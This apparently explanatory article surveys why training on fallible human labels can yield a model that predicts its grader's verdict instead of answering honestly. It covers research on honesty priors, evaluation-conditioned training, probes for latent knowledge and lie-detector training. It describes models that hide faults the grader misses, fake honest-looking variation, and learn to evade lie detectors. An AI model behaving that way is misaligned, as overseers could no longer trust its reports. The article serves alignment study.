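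The data in this case are not ambiguous. They separate the two goals, but the labels favour the wrong one.

Random mistakes have a different effect. If the engineer enters the wrong verdict on 10% of programs, regardless of their content, the model's expected reward for answering "faulty" is

0.95 × 0.9 + 0.05 × 0.1 = 0.86,

so the honest answer is still the better one.

The theorem applies only to agents that get the best possible score in training. If learnable mistakes affected just 1% of the training programs, training to within 0.01 of the best score would not rule out an honest agent, just as it did not rule out the mouse that always ran to the corner. The proof also relies on an earlier result by two of the co-authors, Jon Richens and Tom Everitt, that highly capable agents must have accurate models of their environment. That result assumes the agent's answers affect only its reward.

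In the second theorem, the engineer makes no mistakes in training but would make some elsewhere. Consider two goals:

- U gives 1 point for the answer that is most probably true.
- W gives 1 point for the answer that matches the engineer's verdict.

In training, the engineer's verdict is always the most probable truth, so the goals reward the same answers, but in some other setting they reward different ones. Lemma 1 then applies, and training may produce an agent that predicts the engineer's verdict instead of one that answers honestly.

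### What "indifferent" means

The second theorem applies to training that is indifferent between agents that do equally well in the training settings. Friedl and colleagues formally define training as indifferent between two agents if it may output either one "for all the developers know". The condition therefore depends on what the developers know as well as on the training method. A method that always produced honest agents, for reasons nobody understood, would still count as indifferent. The theorem rules out a guarantee of honesty but does not give the probability that any particular model will be dishonest.

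Their example of training that is not indifferent is a method that trains the agent until it reaches a certain level of capability. This favours a capable agent over a weak one, but it can't help with the code. The honest agent and the one that predicts the engineer do equally well in training, so developers still need a reason to expect the honest one.

One approach adds a term that favours honesty to the training objective. A proposal in the Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* rewards answers that are hard to predict or that change with the model's internal state. Two programs may look equally sound to the engineer even though one has a hidden fault. A model that predicts the engineer's judgement would approve both, but an honest model could tell them apart, so its answers should vary more.

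The same document gives a counterexample. The model could use its internal state as a source of random numbers, choose one of the possibilities that fit what the human can see, and answer as if that possibility were real. Its answers would vary without revealing anything hidden. If predicting the human is much simpler and faster than translating the internal state honestly, this variant is simpler and faster too, so a preference for simple or fast models would favour it over honest translation.

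*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (Harris, Corra and colleagues, 2026) instead adds a description of the grader's reliability to each training prompt. After training, the prompt describes a better grader than any the model has encountered. If the model has learned to satisfy whichever grader the prompt describes, it should give answers that a careful grader would accept.

They tested this on one-digit sums. A user proposed an answer, and the model had to judge whether it was right. Rejecting a wrong answer earned 1 point and accepting it earned s points, where s varied between 0.5 and 1.5. The prompt described the grader's suggestibility. In the test, it described a grader with no suggestibility. Models trained with the descriptions accepted 21.6% of wrong answers on average, compared with 47.9% for models trained without them. Random descriptions gave 47.6%, so the extra text alone did not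 help. Three of the nine training runs failed to overcome the original model's tendency to agree.

This experiment used more correct feedback than its premise implies. Whenever s was below 1, rejecting a wrong answer earned more than accepting it, so part of the training rewarded the intended behaviour. Assigning the rewards also required knowing which sums were right. To apply the method to code, developers would need graders whose reliability varied and was known, and the model would have to extrapolate from them to a grader who never misses a fault.

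### A written statement that selects a rule

Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Task-Level Natural Language Priors as Learning Signals for Low-Resource LLM Training*, test whether a sentence about the task can settle an ambiguity that the examples leave open. They built a set of 200 arithmetic examples called AmbiMath. Each has two inputs and an answer y, where the first input is y − 2 and the second is y + 2. For example, the inputs 15 and 19 give 17. At least two rules fit every example:

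- Add 2 to the first input.
- Subtract 2 from the second input.

The inputs 17 and 5 separate the rules, because the first rule gives 19 and the second gives 3. Such examples appear only in the test.

The researchers wrote two statements. The positive one tells the model to derive the answer from the first input and ignore the other, and the negative one tells it to use the second input. Neither mentions adding or subtracting 2, so the model still has to learn the operation from the examples. Their method, Contrastive Prior Steering, presents each example in three versions: alone, after the positive statement and after the negative statement. If L₀, L₊ and L₋ are the model's errors on the three versions, measured as −log of the probability it gives to the answer y, training minimises

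L₀ + λ · (L₊ − γ · L₋).

The number λ sets the weight of the statements, and γ, which was 0.1, keeps the negative part small. Training makes y more probable after the positive statement and less probable after the negative one. The test prompts contain neither statement.

The table gives the percentage of Llama 3.1 8B's test answers that followed the intended rule. The first input was always a Chinese numeral and the second an English number word, so the researchers could identify an input by its position or by its language.

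| Training method | First input | Second input | Chinese input | English input |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Examples alone | 65.3 | 34.7 | 65.3 | 34.7 |
| Positive statement in the prompt | 54.2 | 51.6 | 56.3 | 36.8 |
| Both statements in one instruction | 77.9 | 77.4 | 69.0 | 84.7 |
| Three versions, y more probable in all | 60.0 | 84.2 | 62.1 | 96.3 |
| Contrastive Prior Steering | 96.3 | 100.0 | 96.8 | 97.4 |

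When trained on the examples alone, the model leaned towards the first input, which shows its inductive bias. Contrastive Prior Steering could strengthen or reverse that preference. The training examples were the same in both cases, so the information that selected the rule must have come from the statements.

Both statements were necessary. With the positive one alone, results ranged from 64.7% to 91.6%, and with the negative one alone, from 26.7% to 92.1%. Rewording the statements left every result above 85%. In a harder version with the rules 2a + 5 and 3b − 2, the method reached only 61.6%, compared with 10.5% for the examples alone.

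Gains on more realistic tasks were smaller. In one task, a model read a synthetic case description and chose between five diagnoses. Half of the training cases included an early suggestion, which was right 70% of the time. The positive statement told the model to treat suggestions as hypotheses instead of evidence. When every suggestion in the test was misleading, accuracy rose from 37.0% to 45.2%. Accuracy on the same cases without suggestions was 68.2%, so the suggestions still had a large effect.

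### Does a sentence count as separating data?

AmbiMath shows that researchers can make a model learn one goal instead of another without separating data. They could choose which of two rules the model learned, even though no training example separated the two.

The training objective doesn't separate them either. Suppose one model always adds 2 to the first input and another always subtracts 2 from the second, both ignoring the statements. Both answer y in all three versions, so if they are equally confident, they have the same L₀, L₊ and L₋. Even a model that followed the negative statement would answer y, because subtracting 2 from the second input also gives y, so the objective penalises a correct answer to the negative version. It must select the rule by changing the model's inductive bias, using what the model already associates with words such as "first" and "ignoring". Gao and colleagues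 measured the direction of early training and found that it soon turned towards the intended rule, but they say this doesn't fully explain the effect.

A weaker claim is still true: ambiguous examples cannot supply the information about which goal is intended, so it has to come from somewhere else. In AmbiMath, it came from people who knew the intended rule and could express it in words that the model connected with the right input.

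The positive statement, "Ignore the second input", is also close to an invariance prior, because it implies that changing that input should not change the answer. A program could teach the same thing by replacing the 19 in the first example with a random number and keeping the answer 17. If the random number is 3, adding 2 to the first input still gives 17, while subtracting 2 from the second gives 1. This observation augmentation would separate the two goals, like recolouring the yellow line in the maze.

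Nobody can write the equivalent altered examples for the code, but someone can still write a sentence such as "Judge whether the program works, not whether an engineer would approve it." This is an advantage of language over labels, but the model would have to connect "works" with its own best estimate of the program's behaviour. In its training text, whether code works will usually match whether people believe it works, so the sentence could be ambiguous too. Gao and colleagues could check their method with inputs such as 17 and 5, but developers have no such check for code that nobody can judge.

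Results also depend on which statements are chosen. On a task of recognising abusive comments, training without statements scored 0.761 on a scale from 0 to 1. Statements that covered only identity stereotypes scored 0.827, a short, general pair about insults and attacks scored 0.852, and the best pair scored 0.864.

### Feedback from inside the model

Two models that behave identically in training may still differ internally. Friedl and colleagues therefore suggest using interpretability, the study of what happens inside a network, to provide feedback. A common tool is a probe, a small classifier that uses a model's internal activity to predict something, such as whether a statement is true.

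Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, tested probes on models that they had trained to answer correctly when the prompt contained the name Alice and to make systematic errors when it contained Bob. On addition problems with Bob in the prompt, for instance, the models accepted sums whose first digit was one too high. The researchers trained the probes on the easiest quarter of the questions in Alice's prompts, then tested them on the hardest quarter in Bob's.

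They scored a probe by how often it ranks a true answer above a false one, where 0.5 is chance. To measure success, they calculated

(probe's score − lower reference) ÷ (upper reference − lower reference).

The lower reference, 0.53 on average, came from probes trained to predict Bob's false answers. The upper reference, 0.87, came from probes trained on correct labels in Alice's prompts. The best type of probe recovered 75% of the difference between the two. The models' internal activity therefore contained much of the information about the correct answer even when their output was false.

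Mallen and colleagues point out that in Alice's prompts, the true answer is also the answer the model will give, so a probe trained on them could have learned to predict either. Most of these probes tracked the truth, which is encouraging, but the labels did not require it. A code-checking model's internal activity may likewise represent both the state of the code and the engineer's likely opinion of it, and a probe trained on code that the engineer judged correctly could learn to detect either.

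Recent results suggest that transfer to new questions is limited. *Generalizable Probes for Detecting Factual Correctness in LLMs* (Bhandari, M R and colleagues, 2026) trained probes on trivia questions and tested them on two other sets of questions. To remove some proxies from the training data, the study added either "True" or "False" after each of the model's answers and trained the probe to predict whether the added word was right. The same long answer appears with both words, so its length can't reveal which word is right. These probes did better than conventional ones in five of six comparisons on new question sets, but still scored only 0.57 to 0.74. The three models were small, with 2 to 3 billion parameters.

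Harder questions are a particular problem because they are the reason for using a probe. In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026), probes trained on simple facts did much worse on questions that required counting facts. Probes trained on arithmetic with one operation did worse on problems with two operations and worse still on problems with three.

*Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2026) examines methods for cases where people can't label the questions of interest. Some use no labels, and others use labels only for easier questions. When the task was to judge the factual accuracy of political statements, nearly every method sorted them by political leaning instead. In another test, each mathematics problem came with a correct and an incorrect solution, and a character in the prompt agreed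 with one of them at random. Most methods lost more than 10 percentage points of accuracy. This failure matters for the code example because the character's opinion is very like the engineer's verdict, and developers without correct labels might not notice the failure.

A better result came from a probe trained only on labelled comparisons of which number is larger. It ranked safe computer commands above malicious ones with a score of 0.87 in a model with 70 billion parameters and 0.67 in one with 8 billion.

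Developers can also train a model using a probe's output as the reward. Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026), in *Features as Rewards*, used probes to reward a model for withdrawing or correcting false claims. The complete system made 58% fewer false claims than the original model. Only 10 of those percentage points came from the model making fewer errors, and the rest depended on probes that detected errors and prompted the model to fix them. The probes learned from the labels of a second model, which could search the web to check claims. Each reward from a probe costs about a ninetieth as much as one from that second model, but the method still requires a grader that can judge the training examples.

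Training on such signals also risks teaching a model to evade the lie detector. Cundy and Gleave (2025) found in *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion* that whether a model becomes honest or learns to evade depends on the detector's accuracy and the training method.

Probes need reliable labels for some questions and a reason to expect the same internal signal to work on harder ones. If it does, probes can help where no expert can judge. Mallen and colleagues could confirm that it did because they knew the answers to the hard questions.

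### Asking for help

Another option is to accept that the agent may have learned the wrong goal and let it ask an expert in unfamiliar situations, as Trinh and colleagues did in CoinRun. They tried five measures of the agent's uncertainty about its next action, with thresholds taken from ordinary training levels. For example, if the threshold was the 20th percentile of the agent's confidence in training, the agent asked whenever its confidence fell below that value. All five measures raised the score on levels with moved coins and did not differ significantly from each other. Asking at random did better than all of them.

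An agent can pursue the wrong goal with complete confidence, so uncertainty about its next move is a poor sign that its goal is wrong. When a separately trained policy decided when to call the expert, the agent scored higher than the expert alone. This shows how useful well-timed help can be, but the policy had trained on the levels that were missing from the agent's own training.

*Learning to Coordinate with Experts* (Danesh, Trinh and colleagues, 2025) studies a more realistic version of the problem, in which the agent has no contact with the expert during training. It must then decide when to hand over control in situations that are new to it. The paper provides a set of test environments with simulated experts for comparing methods.

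In all this work, the expert knows what to do when the agent asks, but the engineer in the code example does not. Code with a subtle fault may look ordinary, so a model that predicts the engineer's verdict may have no reason to ask. If it does ask, the engineer will probably approve the code, as the model had already predicted.

Better tools can change what the engineer can judge. Friedl and colleagues mention Neptune, whose position astronomers inferred from irregularities in the orbit of Uranus before Johann Galle observed it through a telescope in 1846. Similarly, an automatic testing program could reveal faults that the engineer would miss when reading the code. The engineer could then label some of the programs that separate the two goals and add them to the training data. The second theorem would still apply to any faults the testing program missed.
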